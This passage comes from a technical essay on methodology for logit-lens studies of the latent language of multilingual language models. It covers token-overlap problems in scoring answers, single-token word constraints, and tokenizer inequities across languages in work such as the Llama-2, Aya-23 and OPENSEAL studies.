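The union matters because synonyms often share a first token, which should count only once. For the concept "cat" in German, the words are "Katze" and "Kater" (a tomcat), and the paper's example set contains the tokens "Katze" and "Kat" but not "K" or "Ka". This suggests that Dumas and colleagues count the first token the tokenizer would normally produce for each word and leave out shorter prefixes. If so, their method removes some of the false matches that Wendler and colleagues accept.

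The experiments need this precision because the patching tests compare two concepts in two or more languages within the same output distribution. A token credited to the wrong concept could look like a successful transfer.

Including synonyms makes the score a better measure of the concept, though a less direct measure of any particular word. It also makes the languages' chances unequal again, because a language with five words listed in BabelNet has more ways to score than a language with one. Some of that difference may reflect how thoroughly people have documented each language. Where all the synonym sets are fairly complete, the inequality is acceptable, because a language with five common words for a shop has five correct answers.

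### The Aya-23 study

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* shows how much can depend on these scoring choices. It applies synonym sums to 54 translation tasks in three models: Aya-23-8B, trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages; Llama 3.1-8B, trained mainly on English; and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. Each prompt includes five solved examples.

The study's threshold of 0.1 against false matches makes sense because short tokens can collect a lot of stray probability. The paper does not specify whether the threshold applies to each token or to each language's total. Applying it to each token would undo much of the benefit of counting synonyms. If three synonyms each had a probability of 0.06, it would remove all three, while a threshold on the total would keep their combined 0.18.

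The three models differed considerably when translating from English to Chinese. In Llama 3.1, English had the highest probability in nearly every layer, and Chinese appeared only at the end. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese was ahead across most layers. In Aya-23, English was also ahead, but several other languages, including Japanese, appeared between layers 20 and 27.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* interprets the Japanese tokens as a sign that Aya-23 draws on related languages. Shared characters are at least as plausible an explanation. If a Japanese synonym list contains 花, probability on that token could count as Japanese even when the model is preparing a Chinese answer. The study acknowledges that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese tokens probably remains but considers it minimal. Japanese also kept a stable probability in Chinese-LLaMA-2, which officially supports only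 Chinese. Scoring that credited Chinese characters to both languages would produce this pattern even in a model with little reason to use Japanese.

The statistical comparison covers all 54 tasks. For each language, the study measures the area under its probability curve across the layers, then tests whether the areas differ between models. After correction for multiple tests, it reports significant differences between Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, although it names only seven. Llama 3.1 does not officially support four of those seven (Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean), so some of the difference may come from how well each model can do the task rather than from the route it takes.

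The study also finds that the output language has more influence than the input language. Twelve languages had significantly different curves when they were the output language, compared with seven when they were the input language. This is less informative than it seems, because the lens reads the position where the answer begins and the area includes the final layers, where any competent model gives high probability to a word in the output language. Comparing only the middle layers would better test whether the output language affects the model's intermediate processing.

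The contrast between the English-centred and Chinese-adapted models is the most convincing result here, because it is large and English and Chinese rarely share tokens. It supports the idea that the leading language in the middle layers depends on the training data. However, Chinese-LLaMA-2 also has about 20,000 more tokens than the original Llama-2, added to represent Chinese better, so Chinese answers have more whole-word tokens that can be scored. Training is the more likely cause of such a large reversal, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the larger vocabulary.

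## Making sure an answer belongs to only one language

A token can count towards two languages at once for several reasons, including shared characters, which may explain the Japanese probability in Aya-23. The second criterion of Wendler and colleagues, that the next token must belong unambiguously to one language, should prevent such overlap.

In terms of start-token sets, a prompt meets the criterion if the answers in any two tracked languages, $\ell$ and $m$, have no starting token in common:

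$$\text{Start}(w_\ell) \cap \text{Start}(w_m) = \varnothing$$

This condition only requires a token to be unique among the listed answers to one prompt, so the token can still be a different word in another language. Suppose the French answer is "an" ("year"). The English answer, "year", starts with different tokens, so the prompt passes. If a middle layer assigns high probability to the English article "an", that probability is still counted as French. Comparing the token sets doesn't reveal the error, because the English list doesn't include the article. A prompt that clearly calls for a noun makes the error less likely, which is one way the two criteria support each other.

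### Where the overlaps come from

Two answers can overlap in their whole spelling or only at the start:

| Overlap | Example | Would later tokens separate the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical spelling | English and Dutch "water" | No |
| Same first token | "photograph" and French "photographier" | Yes |
| Same first character | Chinese 音乐 and Japanese 音楽 ("music") | Yes |
| Same first byte | Chinese 马 and Japanese 馬 ("horse") | Yes |

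Identical spellings are the hardest case. "Water" has the same tokens in English and Dutch, so the two scores are equal at every layer, even if a researcher scores the whole word. The same is true of 花 ("flower"), which has a single Unicode code point for Chinese and Japanese. The words in the other three rows differ only after the first token, so a single reading at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish them.

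Byte overlaps are easy to miss because the characters can look quite different. In UTF-8, 马 is E9 A9 AC and 馬 is E9 A6 AC, so only the second byte differs. Someone who compares only the written words would accept this pair, even though both start-token sets contain E9. Wendler and colleagues also count first bytes, so the pair would overlap under their scoring in any model with byte fallback.

### Filtering against English

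Wendler and colleagues check each French, German and Russian answer against its English version and drop it if the two share a "prefix token". Their example is "photographier", which shares the token "photo" with "photograph". This could mean that they compare only the first token the tokenizer produces for each word, or that they compare the full start-token sets, including all shorter prefixes.

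The difference matters for a pair such as "flower" and "fleur". The tokenizer would normally begin "flower" with a piece longer than "fl", so the first filter would keep the pair, but the second would drop it because both sets contain "f" and "fl".

The score adds up the full sets, so only the second filter guarantees that no probability counts twice. In the invented reading from earlier, "fl" had a probability of 0.06 and "f" had 0.02. If the answer were "fleur" instead of 花, these tokens would give French 0.08 without any evidence of a French word. The error is small next to an English score of 0.68, but it could matter in a layer where both scores are low.

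The published word counts don't show which filter they used. For the 132 English words, the lists contain 114 Russian answers, 104 German ones and 57 French ones. Russian uses a different alphabet, so its missing answers were presumably removed by the separate check for translation failures. The much larger French losses would be consistent with the stricter filter, but English has borrowed so many French words that the looser filter might have removed as many.

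German may have lost few words partly because it capitalises nouns. The token strings "Hand" and "hand" share no prefix, so this pair would pass either filter if the lists keep the capitals. A model that favoured the capitalised English word "Hand" would then add to the German score.

A less strict option is to keep the pair and remove the shared tokens from both sets. For "flower" and "fleur", this would leave English with 0.60 and French with nothing, which describes that reading fairly. It works less well for "photograph" and "photographier", where the model would probably begin either word with the shared token.

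### Why English is not enough

Wendler and colleagues check answers only against English, which is enough for their graphs because they compare English with one other language at a time. The translation task also involves a third language, the one the model translates from, but they report that its probability was zero throughout.

A check against English alone would not be enough for a study that tracks more languages at once. The word for "wing" is "ala" in both Spanish and Italian. It doesn't share a starting token with "wing", so it passes the check in both languages, and a probability of 0.40 on "ala" would count as 0.40 for each.

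Checking $n$ languages against English takes $n-1$ comparisons per concept, while checking all of them against each other takes

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For the five languages in the Llama-2 experiments, comparing one language with each of the others takes 4 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 10. These numbers rise to 12 and 78 for the 13 languages in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, and to 26 and 351 for 27 languages. A computer can do this in moments, but every comparison is another chance for a concept to fail, and concepts often fail when the languages are related.

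### Keeping every tracked set separate

Whenever Dumas and colleagues track several sets of starting tokens in one output distribution, they make sure that no two sets share a token, whether the sets represent different languages or different concepts.

Their first patching experiment shows why they need both. They took a hidden state from a prompt that translates one concept from German to Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translates another from French to Chinese. In their illustration, the first concept is "book" and the second is "lemon". The result depended on the layer:

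- **Layers 0–11:** Llama-2-7B still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- **Layers 12–16:** it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- **From about layer 16:** it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model determines the output language before the concept. A token that counted towards both "limone" and "libro" would make it harder to tell when the model determines the concept, even though both words are Italian.

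Two concepts in Italian, Chinese and English give six sets and 15 pairs to compare. "Libro", "limone" and "lemon" all begin with "l", so this example would fail the check if single letters counted. This also suggests that Dumas and colleagues score only the first token a tokenizer would normally produce. Their check compares many sets, but each set seems to contain fewer tokens than in the Llama-2 study.

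Synonyms make the condition harder to meet. Two of the three French words listed for "shop", "commerce" and "boutique", are also English words. If the English list includes "boutique", the French and English sets overlap and the concept can't be used for that comparison. If the English list omits it, all probability on "boutique" counts as French, even if some of it comes from the English word. Listing more synonyms therefore rules out some concepts, but it also reveals overlaps that would otherwise be missed.

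The check covers only the languages that an experiment tracks together, which keeps some data that a broader check would discard. "Ala" is unusable when both Spanish and Italian are candidates, but it works well for comparing Italian with Chinese. However, each group of languages may end up with different concepts. If English leads by more in one group than in another, the difference could come from the words.

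### Chinese and Japanese words with different characters

A third approach is to avoid overlaps when choosing the vocabulary. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, studied models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. They needed to tell Japanese from Chinese in the middle layers, so they used a database comparing Japanese and Chinese vocabulary to select words with the same meaning but different characters. They then had GPT-4 translate the Japanese words into English and French and corrected its mistakes, which gave them 166 sets of parallel words.

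"Different characters" appears to mean that the two words are not identical. One of Zhong and colleagues' example prompts uses "music", which is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese, so the first character is the same. This pair would be useless with first-token scoring, but it works for them because they score every token of the answer and the second character differs. "Preparation" (准备 in Chinese, 準備 in Japanese) is a safer pair because its first characters differ, as do their first bytes (E5 and E6).

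The word list therefore avoids overlaps between Chinese and Japanese only for a particular way of scoring. A researcher who scored these 166 sets by reading a single token would bring back some of the overlaps that the selection seems to have removed. The selection also covers only Chinese and Japanese, so English and French answers can still overlap.

### The case of Lucie-7B

That gap may have affected the results for Lucie-7B, a French model trained from scratch on similar amounts of French and English text. Zhong and colleagues gave each specialised model cloze prompts in its own language. The models trained from scratch for Japanese, Chinese and Arabic relied mainly on those languages and used little English. Lucie-7B was the exception and sometimes gave the English answers a higher probability than the French ones. Zhong and colleagues think this is probably because some of the English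 answers are also French words.

This is plausible, because French is the only one of the four languages that shares an alphabet with English. But identical spellings alone could not put English ahead. Suppose a share $s$ of the answers has the same spelling in both languages, with an average probability of $p$. For the remaining answers, let the French words average $f$ and the English words $e$. The difference between the two curves is then

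$$[sp + (1-s)f] - [sp + (1-s)e] = (1-s)(f-e)$$

Words shared by both languages add equally to the French and English scores, so they shrink the gap between the two but can't change which language leads. If 20% of the words on the list are shared, a French lead of 0.40 among the other words becomes 0.32 over the whole list.

A different kind of overlap could explain this. The listed English answer might also be a French word that competes with the listed French answer. For instance, the list might have "email" for English and "courriel" for French, though many French writers would use "email". A model that answered "email" in a French sentence would be using ordinary French, but the experiment would record the answer as English. This combines the cloze task's missing-synonym problem with the attribution problem. Comparing "email" with "courriel" would not reveal the overlap, because the two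 words start with different letters.

Another possible explanation is that Lucie-7B really does use English in its middle layers for some French prompts. English was one of the two main languages in its training text, and French is much closer to English than Japanese, Chinese or Arabic are. One could test this by removing every English answer that appears in a French dictionary and redrawing the curves. If English still led in the same layers, overlapping words would not explain its lead.

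### Keeping words that overlap

Bayazit and colleagues also remove prompts with mismatched translations, but unlike Wendler and colleagues, they do not drop a word just because it shares a prefix with its English version.

Such a filter would remove many concepts under their design, because they use the same set of concepts for every language. The prompt counts are consistent with a set of 69. The copy and cloze tasks each have 414 prompts (69 concepts in 6 languages), and the translation task has 16,146 (69 concepts, 9 target languages and 26 source languages for each target). If a concept fails in French, they have to drop it from every language to keep the set the same. With 27 languages and 351 pairs, a strict check might leave almost no concepts.

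The drawback is that some candidates are nearly impossible to tell apart. The cloze graphs include Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, and the word for "flower" is "flor" in all three. Suppose "flor" has a probability of 0.60 at some layer and "flower" has 0.20, ignoring the shorter prefixes. The raw scores are then 0.60 for each of the three languages and 0.20 for English, which add up to 2.0. Normalising gives each of the three 30% and English 10%.

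If Spanish were the only one of the three languages on the list, it would have 75% and English 25%. Adding the other two reduces dominance from 0.75 to 0.30 and raises the entropy from 0.8 to 1.9 bits, even though the model's output distribution is the same. The pivot rate is also unreliable, because three languages tie for first. Depending on how the software breaks ties, a Spanish prompt could count as a pivot to Galician. The raw curves are still readable, as long as one doesn't treat the Galician curve as a separate finding.

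In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) also keep overlapping words, but they record how much the words overlap and report results by degree of overlap. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and tested its word translation at 200 points during training. The test covers all 72 translation directions and 100 concepts. They argue that requiring unique first tokens has helped restrict earlier studies to frequent, simple nouns, and they wanted a vocabulary closer to natural language.

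Words with identical spelling and meaning, such as "ala", make up 4.4% of the word pairs. The rule is stricter for the solved examples in the prompt, whose words must differ across languages, because an example with the same word on both sides could suggest that the task is to copy.

The model first learned to translate words whose tokens fully overlap with the source word, then words with partial overlap. It produced its first translations without any overlap only after about 11 billion tokens of training. For part of that time, more than half of its outputs were copies of the source word or of something else in the prompt. Without this grouping, a single accuracy figure would have suggested some ability to translate when the model could mostly just copy.

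One of its errors also shows a limit of the disjoint-set check. When the model had to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it answered "irréparable" instead of "erroné". The correct French word shares no starting token with the German one, so the pair would pass the check. But the first token of the model's answer, "irr", would be scored as German, even though the model went on to write a French word. Körner and colleagues interpret this as copying the first token and then continuing in the target language. If so, scoring the token as German is not entirely wrong, but the score doesn't show which language the rest of the answer is in.

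### Lost words or contaminated scores

Dropping words mainly makes the results less precise. A French list with 57 words instead of 132 makes a confidence interval about 50% wider, if the answers vary equally in both lists. Dropping words also changes which words the results describe, since the remaining French words are those that look least like English. Shared words left in a list are harder to deal with, because a longer list has the same problem if the same proportion of its words are shared.

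A token shared with English adds the same amount to both languages' scores, which pulls the two curves together. Leftover overlaps therefore can't easily create an English phase, so the English-first pattern in Llama-2 is fairly safe from this error. But overlap alone could make a model seem to use little English, or make English seem to lead by less in French than in Chinese.

This affects how to interpret Bayazit and colleagues' comparison, in which English was weaker in Apertus than in Llama-2. Four of their nine target languages (Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Chinese) do not use the Latin alphabet, so their words share practically no starting tokens with English. The paper's graphs show each target language separately. If English is also weaker in Apertus for these four, shared prefixes are not the cause of the difference.

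For a new study, it seems best to keep the overlapping words, mark them, and draw the curves with and without them. Any claim about which language the model is using should be based on the words that don't overlap, while the full list shows whether that claim extends to ordinary vocabulary. Each group needs enough words for this. In the data of Körner and colleagues, identical words average only four or five per hundred, so a separate curve for them would mean little unless they were pooled over many language pairs.

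## Which languages the constraints favour

Dropping words that overlap with English already shortens some word lists. Requiring every answer to be a single token would shorten them much more, and by very different amounts. Wendler and colleagues used the same words for repetition and cloze, and counted how many of them Llama-2's tokenizer keeps whole:

| Language | Words | Single-token words | Share |
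|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| English | 132 | 132 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

The Estonian row comes from a supplementary test on Llama-2-7B. The translation lists depend on the language pair and are often shorter. Those with Chinese answers, for example, have 115 to 132 words.

The shares partly reflect the choice of starting words. Wendler and colleagues started from single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so those two languages are at 100% by construction. The other rows describe translations of words chosen to suit Chinese and English. If they had started from single-token Russian words, Russian would be at 100% and Chinese would be lower. The filter against English look-alikes also affects the French and German rows, since a word like "table" probably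 has its own token only because it is also an English word. The table is therefore a good guide to the single-token words available for this experiment, but a poor measure of how well Llama-2's vocabulary covers each language.

A strict one-token rule would cut the Russian list from 115 words to 15. Because the margin of error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, the Russian margin would become about 2.8 times as wide. Estonian would have one word left, too few to average.

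### Why Chinese gets whole words so cheaply

Every merge in byte-pair encoding takes up a place in the vocabulary. The Chinese word 花 ("flower") is a single character, so in Llama-2 it needs no merges once that character is in the vocabulary. The German "Blume" has five letters and needs up to four merges, and the Russian цветок needs up to five. Other words also use some of the intermediate pieces, but every merge has to compete with frequent English letter pairs.

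The constraints usually favour English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares ten tokenizers and attributes their largely English vocabularies to their training text. But the amount of text in each language can't be the whole explanation. Llama-2 was trained on slightly more German than Chinese, yet single-token words were easier to find in Chinese. A common Chinese character gets a token because it appears in many different words, and it can then also serve as a word by itself, whereas a German noun has to be frequent itself to get one.

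Grammar probably matters too. Russian nouns have six cases and Estonian nouns have fourteen. This divides a word's occurrences among many spellings, so each spelling is less likely to become a token.

Script has a separate effect, which Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, shows fairly clearly. Churchill and Skiena compared the same sentences in the traditional Tifinagh script and in Latin letters, and the Latin version took far fewer tokens. More generally, they found that small languages in Latin script, such as Danish and Norwegian, need few tokens, while Hindi, Bangla and Urdu need many despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. Familiar letters keep the pieces of a word reasonably long, but the word can still take more than one token, as in Estonian, which also uses the Latin alphabet.

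Giving every language the same training data would not fully remove the imbalance. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that identically trained tokenizers still compress some languages better than others, and that training them on parallel text (the same content in each language) barely helps. Letting tokens extend across spaces helped substantially. Vietnamese illustrates a possible reason. It puts a space between syllables, so "máy tính" ("computer") can never be one token if the tokenizer always splits at spaces.

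Some models avoid learned vocabularies, such as CANINE, which reads Unicode characters, and ByT5, which reads bytes. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) describes both as eliminating the disparity between languages, which seems too strong. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) found that the same text is over four times longer in bytes for Burmese or Tibetan than for Chinese. Such models would also be worse for a probe that needs one-unit answers. With characters as units, Chinese would keep its one-character words, but English would have only "a" and "I". With bytes, even 花 would take three units.

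### Newer and larger vocabularies

Researchers usually measure inequality between tokenizers with the tokenization premium, the average number of tokens a sentence needs relative to its English translation. For $n$ sentence pairs, tokenizer $\tau$ and language $\ell$,

$$\text{premium}_\tau(\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\tau(x_i^{\ell})|}{|\tau(x_i^{\text{en}})|}$$

where $|\tau(x)|$ is the number of tokens in $x$. A premium of 3 means that the language needs three times as many tokens as English. The 2023 paper found differences of up to 15 times, for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Churchill and Skiena calculated premiums from 997 sentence pairs per language, and a selection shows how they vary across four tokenizers with increasingly large vocabularies:

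| Language | Mistral 7B (about 33,000 tokens) | OLMo 2 (100,000) | Llama 3 (127,000) | GPT-4o (200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 2.98 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hebrew | 3.47 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 1.49 |
| Hindi | 4.65 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bangla | 5.01 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Shan | 12.65 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

A larger vocabulary doesn't help every language. Llama 3 has almost four times as many tokens as Mistral 7B, and Vietnamese and Hindi benefit a lot, but the premiums for Hebrew, Bangla and Shan go up. Part of the increase may come from more efficient tokenization of English, which raises every other language's premium. GPT-4o's tokenizer is much more even across languages, though Shan still needs eight times as many tokens as English.

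Small differences in such tables mean little. *Inherited Weights* (2026), an audit of 31 languages and seven tokenizers, found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights using the same tokenizer.

A very low premium can be a sign that the tokenizer cannot represent the language. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese with the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, which would make Chinese more than three times as efficient as English. They suggest that T5's vocabulary started out with many Chinese characters, but they found only ten characters in it that take three bytes in UTF-8, as ordinary Chinese characters do. T5 more likely replaces whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. *Inherited Weights* ran into this problem with Tucano, a Brazilian model, and left out the affected figures.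 A researcher who chose T5 for its low Chinese premium would find almost no Chinese answers to score.

The premium is also only indirect evidence about single-token words, because it counts every token in a sentence. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, measure what a probe designer needs more directly. Their single token retention rate is the percentage of words on a fixed list $W$ that a tokenizer $T$ keeps whole:

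$$\text{STRR}(T; W) = \frac{100}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big(|T(w)| = 1\big)$$

The last column of the first table gives the same quantity for Llama-2 on the lists of Wendler and colleagues. Nayeem and colleagues' version has the advantage of using words chosen without reference to a tokenizer's vocabulary. They took 1,000 common words and their translations for each language pair, and tested six tokenizers with vocabularies of about 128,000 to 255,000 tokens, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

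All six tokenizers kept the great majority of the English words whole. Chinese also did well, especially with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, while Hindi had the lowest share of whole words with every tokenizer. The languages that suited Llama-2 are therefore still among the easiest to study, even with vocabularies four to eight times as large, though researchers can now expect longer word lists.

Chinese would seem the hardest of Nayeem and colleagues' languages by average tokens per word, the more common measure. They report 1.8 to 2.4 tokens per Chinese word in running text, compared with about 1.2 per English word. Qwen2.5 had the highest Chinese average but also one of the two highest shares of single-token Chinese words. These results are hard to reconcile, particularly because the average implies 2.4 tokens for a word of about 1.7 characters. The way they split Chinese text into words may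 have added tokens, for instance if they inserted spaces. The list-based measure is better for choosing probe words, provided that words are tested in the position they will have in the prompt. A word may have a token only with a leading space, as "flower" does in Llama-2.

### Requiring one token in all five languages

Each language that has to meet the one-token rule removes more concepts. As an illustration, take the 139 Chinese words and suppose that whether a concept survives in German has nothing to do with whether it survives in French or Russian. Ignoring the small loss in English, the expected number of concepts that are single tokens in all five languages is

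$$139 \times \frac{45}{139} \times \frac{31}{139} \times \frac{15}{139} \approx 1.1$$

The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong. Common concepts tend to have common words in every language, so a concept whose Russian word is one token is more likely than average to have one-token words in German and French. The true number is probably higher than 1.1, though the published totals allow anything from zero to 15, the number of single-token Russian words. Running Llama-2's tokenizer over the word lists, which are public in wendlerc's *llm-latent-language* data set on Hugging Face, would give the exact number.

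With first-token scoring and the full lists of 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, the same calculation gives about 35 concepts instead of one. This is the main practical argument for first-token scoring, despite the false matches it produces.

The calculation also suggests why studies of many languages rarely require whole-word tokens. Even if 90% of the remaining concepts survived each added language, a far higher rate than for any of the European languages in Llama-2, only about nine of 139 concepts would be left after adding 26 languages.

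### The Chinese exception in repetition

The choice of single-token words may affect the results as well as the sample size. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization caused the one exception to the English-first pattern, the Chinese repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rose at least as fast as that of the English one. All their Chinese words are single tokens, and they think the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own tokens. They also argue that poor tokenization forces a model's hidden states through an English-biased space.

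Tokenization is a plausible explanation for this. A middle layer can already point towards a concept's word in the target language if that word is a single token. If the word is split into fragments, the English word may be the closest token that expresses the whole concept. If this explanation is right, the English phase should be weakest in French, stronger in German and strongest in Russian.

Estonian should then have the strongest English phase of all, with only one single-token word in 99. In the repetition task, however, Wendler and colleagues report that Estonian behaved most like Chinese, with the Estonian word overtaking the English one in the intermediate layers. Whole-word tokens therefore did not cause the early rise in Estonian.

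One possible explanation is that copying is easy regardless of how many tokens a word has. At the opening quotation mark, the model only has to copy the word's first token from earlier on the same line. Llama-2 may also have learned so little Estonian that it processes the word as a string of fragments, which would leave no clear concept for an English word to express. This second explanation fits Chinese poorly, because the model translates the Chinese words competently, so the two languages may look alike for different reasons.

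Scoring could also contribute. The Estonian word for "flower" is "lill", and its possible starting tokens include "l" and "li", which also begin words in many other languages. Some of the probability counted as Estonian may therefore belong to other words. This would raise the Estonian curve a little in any task, so it does not explain why Estonian overtook English early in repetition but only in the final layers in translation.

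Comparing words within one language would test the tokenization hypothesis better than comparing languages, since Chinese differs from Russian in much more than the number of tokens per word. The existing lists contain 45 German words with one token and 59 with several, and the French list splits into 31 and 25. If whole-word tokens shorten the detour, the English phase should be weaker for the single-token words in each list. Single-token words also tend to be more frequent, so the two groups would need to have similar frequencies. Another test would give the model the same word in two forms, as its usual token and as a sequence of smaller ones. This keeps the word constant, but the model will rarely have seen the second form in training.

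Chinese was chosen as the cleanest case, but if the hypothesis is right, its single-token words would be the ones for which the English phase is weakest. The Chinese results would then underestimate Llama-2's English phase for the language as a whole. The selection doesn't remove the effect, because the same Chinese words show a strong English phase in translation and cloze.

### What the other Estonian tests add

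In translation, Estonian followed the usual English-first pattern. Llama-2-7B could do the task, but it succeeded much less often in Estonian than in the main test languages.

In the cloze task, Llama-2-7B had a final-layer success rate of 0%. The Estonian answers had slightly more probability in the intermediate layers, where the lens decoded to English, than in the final layer. The English words suggest that the model understood some of the meaning of the Estonian sentences. But when a model never gives the expected answer, the lack of a late shift to Estonian could be due to its poor command of the language, an unnatural machine-translated sentence, or a valid synonym missing from the list. Researchers should probably set a minimum success rate before they interpret any curve, and report the languages that fall short.

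The languages with the fewest single-token words also tend to be the ones in which a model performs worst, so a study that requires both single-token answers and adequate model performance will mostly describe languages that the model handles well. First-token scoring addresses only the shortage of single-token words. Bayazit and colleagues use it but still exclude very low-resource languages from their set of 27.

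### A new model can mean a new word list

Whether a word is a single token depends on the tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena counted the three-byte characters in each vocabulary, which include everyday Chinese characters as well as Japanese, Hindi, Thai and several other scripts. Mistral 7B has 2,531 and OLMo 2 has 1,056, although OLMo 2's vocabulary is three times as large. Llama 3 has 3,639 and GPT-4o has 4,561. These counts are only upper limits on the number of Chinese characters, but they show that a Chinese word list built for one model may not work for another, and that a larger vocabulary does not necessarily allow a longer list.

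Suppose a researcher builds the longest possible list for each of two models and finds that English leads by 0.30 in the first and by 0.20 in the second. The second model may rely less on English, but the gap may also be smaller because its larger Chinese vocabulary let rarer words onto the list, and both curves are lower for rarer words. Using the first model's list for both avoids this, but some of its words may take two or three tokens in the second model, and their scores would then include probability from other words.

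The safest comparison uses only the words that are single tokens in both models, with results on each model's full list as a check. This works best for models with related tokenizers. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both base their vocabularies on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they should share many usable words. The older vocabularies of multilingual BERT and M2M-100 have much less in common with the others in the study. A shared list also tends to favour very frequent words, so the comparison is fairer but covers a narrower range of words.

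### Why a Southeast Asian study tested Chinese

*OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) illustrates the tendency to choose Chinese. The paper adapts OLMo 2, a mainly English model, to Southeast Asian languages, and its logit-lens experiment uses the Chinese cloze task. Chinese is one of the model's ten training languages, alongside Burmese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, so the choice is legitimate, but the paper gives no reason for preferring it to the other nine.

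Token efficiency alone would have favoured other languages. The data pairs sentences with English translations, so comparing token counts gives a rough estimate of how many tokens each language needs per English token under OLMo 2's tokenizer. Chinese needs about 1.5, while Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog need about 1.2. Thai needs 2.7, Tamil more than 5, and Burmese and Khmer about 6.

A more likely reason seems to be that a ready-made test was available. Nguyen and colleagues present their experiment as an extension of the Llama-2 study, whose main word lists cover five languages. Of these, they trained their model only on English and Chinese. A cloze test in Indonesian would have required new sentences, translations and checks for overlap, including overlap with English words, which use the same alphabet.

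They compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model at successive points in training. One was trained on the new languages using only parallel text, and the other using only separate text in each language. Both were also trained again on some of OLMo 2's earlier English data. Before layer 20 of 32, neither Chinese nor English answers had meaningful probability. Both versions clearly favoured English around layer 24 and shifted towards Chinese in deeper layers. Around layer 30, Chinese answers overtook English ones abruptly and early in training in the separate-text version, but only late in training in the parallel-text version.

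Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the parallel version "thinks" more in English, and suggest that this may reflect better transfer between languages. Both versions share a tokenizer, so the difference can't come from a change in tokenization. The link to transfer is more speculative, because every parallel example puts an English sentence next to its translation, and this alone might keep English words probable for longer.

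It is also unclear how far the finding extends to the other nine languages. On BLEU, a 0–100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, the parallel version scored 45.9 for English to Chinese, 18.0 for Khmer and 9.3 for Burmese. BLEU scores are not strictly comparable between target languages, but gaps this large suggest that the model is much better at Chinese. Because the model is weaker in Burmese and Khmer and needs about six tokens for every English one, these languages could easily behave more like Estonian did in Llama-2. Indonesian would be a practical next test, because the model translates into it well (49.5) and its words should split into relatively few tokens.

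## Which words and concepts the constraints favour

The constraints also favour some words over others within each language. Even a long list of Chinese words can leave out most of what people write in Chinese, and a model may process the missing words differently in its middle layers. Wendler and colleagues describe their words as "mostly nouns", so their results are weak evidence about verbs and almost none about words such as "of" and "the".

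### What each rule removes

The single-token rule favours short, frequent words, and a second word list gives an idea of how strongly. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) publishes 64 words with Mandarin translations, from a set chosen to vary in length and type for a study of free writing. Only 25 have a one-character translation, the length of every Chinese example in the Llama-2 paper. A one-character rule would allow "water", "hand", "big" and "eat" but exclude "culture", "information", "police" and "computer", which take two characters each.

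Of those 25 words, nine are nouns, seven are adjectives, six are verbs, and the rest are "yes", "no" and "please". Most of the other 39 are nouns. A one-character rule would not by itself produce a noun-heavy list, at least from this starting point, so something else in the Llama-2 procedure must favour nouns.

The filter against shared beginnings removes cognates and international vocabulary. Schut and colleagues deliberately included such words, including "ballet", "bus", "radio" and "taxi", and counted 14 of 75 Dutch entries spelled the same as in English. A list without them contains fewer words for modern technology, transport and institutions. The filter removes no Chinese words because Chinese uses a different script, so the French list differs from the Chinese one in subject matter as well as length.

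Requiring a one-word English translation excludes concepts that English expresses with a phrase. Mandarin has 哥哥 for an older brother and 弟弟 for a younger one, and Schut and colleagues list both under "brother". A list built from one-word equivalents has to drop this distinction or use only one of the two words to translate "brother". Dumas and colleagues mention but do not study a more extreme case, the German word "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature). Going through English would matter most for such concepts, since the model would have no single English word to use.

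The rule that the answer must be obvious favours things that are easy to define, and is probably also why most of the nouns are there. GPT-4 had to write a sentence that begins with the target word, and the published examples all start with "A" and a blank, then a description. This format works well for "ball" and "rock", but it is awkward for "give" or "slow" and hardly works for "of".

Schut and colleagues rejected prompts with only one plausible continuation, such as "He went to the bank to withdraw", where only "money" fits. Wendler and colleagues had the opposite aim, so this prompt would presumably have suited them.

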